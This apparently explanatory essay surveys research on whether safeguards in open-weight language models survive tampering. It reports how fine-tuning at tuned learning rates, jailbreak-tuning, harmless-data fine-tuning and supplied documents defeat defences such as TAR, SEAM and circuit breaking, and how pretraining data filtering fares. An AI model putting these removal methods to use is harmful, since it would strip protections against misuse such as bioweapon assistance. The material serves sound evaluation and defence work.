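*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) raised the problem of settings. Its co-authors include Peter Henderson, who had helped introduce self-destructing models two years earlier. Casper and colleagues cite the study as evidence that results depend on the attacker's hyperparameters, and that a safeguard can withstand some attacks and fail against others. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites its findings that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made the model less fluent and less capable in unrelated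 areas.

Outside researchers have generally found less resistance than developers have. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best result outside testers have confirmed is several hundred training steps. Each step uses a batch of examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks. With 16 examples in a batch, 10,000 examples make 625 steps.

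*TamperBench* searches for the attacker's best settings instead of choosing them in advance. It runs 40 trials for each pairing of a model and an attack, and considers only those in which the model loses no more than 10 per cent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. From these it keeps the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score. When the search maximised harmfulness without this limit, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 per cent. A model in that state may comply with harmful requests but be little help with them.

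They tried nine attacks on 21 models, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 within the limit. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45 per cent for the undefended model. About 8 points of the difference came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

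The team also applied seven published defences, including the self-destructing design SDD, to three models, using the settings each defence's developers recommended. For both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the SDD-defended model's average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's. The search counted only attacks that left general ability largely intact, so this is direct evidence against SDD. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7 and 9 per cent, but average harmfulness still reached at least 0.70.

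Larger models did no better. In a shorter search, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, although neither had an added defence.

*TamperBench* does not include SEAM, so these results don't show whether SEAM's collapse would survive a similar search. They also measure willingness to answer harmful requests, and Tamirisa and colleagues had already found TAR much less effective at preserving refusals than at suppressing knowledge.

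### TAR at five learning rates

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recover suppressed knowledge. They measured their progress with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology related to biological weapons, on which guessing would score 25 per cent. They varied the learning rate and, following Qi and colleagues, shuffled the training examples differently in each of three repeated runs.

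They report the average number of steps before a model scored above 60 per cent or broke down. They count a model as broken down if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, has doubled. None of the TAR runs ended in a breakdown.

| Learning rate | Steps, undefended model | Steps, TAR | Final score, TAR | TAR's steps × learning rate, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 93 | 510 | 30.7% | 510 |
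| 0.000005 | 30 | 126 | 60.9% | 630 |
| 0.000008 | 20 | 76 | 62.0% | 608 |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 66 | 63.8% | 660 |
| 0.00003 | 10 | 66 | 61.8% | 1,980 |

At a learning rate of 0.00001, the TAR model passed 60 per cent after about 66 steps. The 510 in the first row is presumably the step at which the run ended, since that model never reached 60 per cent and the same number appears for other defences whose final scores fell short. A developer who tested TAR only at 0.000001 would conclude that it held for the whole run, but at ten times that rate it lasted for about an eighth as many steps.

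Even the first row may make TAR look better than it is. Multiplying the steps by the learning rate roughly measures how far the attack could have moved the weights. The attacks at the three middle rates succeeded when this product was between 608 and 660 millionths, but the slowest attack stopped at 510, so it may have ended too soon. This comparison is crude because the learning rate changed during each run. It also doesn't explain the results for RepNoise, a defence that adds noise to the model's internal response to harmful text. RepNoise kept the score to 46.8 per cent through 510 steps at the lowest rate, but failed after 40 steps at a rate five times as high.

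At a learning rate of 0.00001, the attack took 66 steps against TAR, compared with 20 against the undefended model and 23 to 43 against most of the other defences. An attacker would barely notice the extra steps.

A score above 60 per cent is an imperfect sign of recovered knowledge. The undefended model began at 48.2 per cent and passed 60 within 20 steps, too few to teach it much biology. Tamirisa and colleagues measured 70.5 per cent for its close predecessor without any fine-tuning. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from learning how to answer the test, but this probably does not explain all of TAR's rise from 29 per cent.

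The sweep's results also conflict with TAR's original tests, in which the defence withstood most of the attacks on biological knowledge. The two teams' attacks, or their copies of the defended model, must have differed in a way that affected the results. Until someone identifies the difference, a developer can't safely use either team's settings to predict what another attacker will achieve.

### Other optimisers and other data

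An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Wang and colleagues tested SEAM against two standard ones, AdamW and SGD. Some newer optimisers also use the curvature of the loss landscape, and Rosati and colleagues found that these could undo earlier defences very easily. They still follow gradients, so even a fairly small departure from the usual training method can affect whether a defence holds.

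Departing further from what a defence assumes doesn't always help the attacker. One of the attacks in *TamperBench* leaves the weights unchanged and alters the model's internal representation of a request as it runs. On models with 7 or 8 billion weights, this attack raised harmfulness less than the fine-tuning attacks did.

The developer also has to guess what the attacker will train on. For 14 of the 21 models in *TamperBench*, the most damaging attack was a kind of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful training examples with prompts meant to trick a model out of refusing. Its average score was 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary full fine-tuning on harmful examples, so an attacker gained little from the more elaborate data.

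Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's ordinary safety training, and it can also undo an added defence. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal response to text on a forbidden subject. The defence quickly became ineffective when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. An attacker would not need any dangerous material to remove it, and an honest user could do so by accident.

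### Harmful answers without training

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got models defended by SEAM and TAR to comply without any fine-tuning, raising success rates from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent.

The assumption that an attacker must train the model is doubtful because the model may already contain the knowledge he wants. It learned from vast amounts of text before the developer added any defence, and a defence that only teaches it to refuse leaves that knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research finding that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more fine-tuning can revive an ability hidden this way. This would explain why a few dozen steps are so often enough.

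### A model that never learned the material

O'Brien and colleagues removed dangerous material from the training data before they trained a model. Because the model never had that knowledge, an attacker needs suitable texts to teach it, and choosing a better learning rate can't replace them. The defence involves no trigger and no planned collapse.

They used another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to biological weapons. A program then searched the training data and flagged documents containing at least two of the terms. The stricter filter deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. The milder filter did the same in that phase, but in a shorter final phase it used a small classifier to decide which flagged documents to keep. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power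 needed for training.

They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio, so they dropped questions that three other models had guessed correctly from the answers alone. They also made a second version of the test in which the model assessed each answer without seeing the alternatives.

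The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of existing defences added after training. They saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Training on Wikipedia, which undid circuit breaking, did not change the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

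All of these attacks used a learning rate of 0.00002. Rosati and colleagues found that the rate matters here too: the strictly filtered model had reached only 47.6 per cent after 510 steps at 0.00001, but it passed 60 per cent after about 126 steps at 0.00003.

The second result is hard to reconcile with 10,000 steps of resistance, but the test may partly explain the difference. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until they reached about 50 per cent on the public version of WMDP-Bio. A filtered model that passes 60 per cent after 126 steps has therefore done better than the unfiltered model did after training on everything the filter removed. It may have learned more about how to answer the questions than about biology. The filtered model also resisted for longer than TAR at the same rate, although it began with a higher score.

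### What an attacker has to supply

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not many in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands. Their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost roughly $100 if each rented for $3 an hour. Casper and colleagues suggest that attacks of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

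The data may be a bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. An attacker might need expert help to assemble text that would teach a model something dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues think this could cost tens of thousands of dollars, but nobody has established how much such data the attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

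An attacker may be able to avoid training altogether by giving the model a document to read. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they were given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. This failure may be less serious because someone who can find the right document could often read it without the model's help.

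Filtering also seems to work only for certain harms. It can keep a model from learning precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data. But a model doesn't need such facts to be abusive or to try to fulfil a harmful request, and earlier studies found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer. Casper and colleagues add that filtering appears to work better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics, and that one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective.

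The strict filter discards many harmless documents, and the experiments used fairly small models that were not competitive with the best of their size. A larger model might piece together the missing knowledge from the documents that remain. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about dangerous biology to the training data, but this gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and in some cases it raised the model's score on the test.

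### When a stated limit is a good answer

Developers of model defences can reply that no defence resists every attacker, and that it is legitimate to specify which ones a defence is meant to stop. Security engineers routinely do this. Aucsmith did not claim that his kernel would stop an owner with specialised hardware, and Intel and AMD say that their processors are not meant to resist certain physical attacks. The reply is convincing if the people who actually alter the model are likely to stay within the stated limits.

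Many of those people are not attackers. Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, which means preventing accidents and casual misuse, from security, which means resisting a determined attacker. A company that adapts a model to answer customers' questions has no reason to search for settings that remove the model's safeguards. A defence that survives ordinary fine-tuning would be useful to that company even if an expert could defeat it quickly.

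*TamperBench* offers some evidence that defences can work in this setting. Its researchers designed a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2 per cent harmful data, and tuned two defences to resist it. Booster, meant to reduce the effect of harmful training steps, lowered harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After a full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 in every case.

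The reply also holds when somebody can enforce the limits. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can cap the number of steps, fix the learning rate and inspect the data. A defence that works only under those conditions may be adequate there, but the company can no longer enforce them once it publishes the weights.

For a released model, the reply depends on how hard it is for an attacker to go outside the limits. An emulator's slowdown deters someone who wants to play a game, and having to collect expert data on biological weapons may deter an attacker too. But changing the learning rate only requires changing one number and running the training again, so TAR's resistance at a learning rate of 0.000001 gives a developer almost no evidence of how it would hold up against an attacker who is free to use 0.00001.
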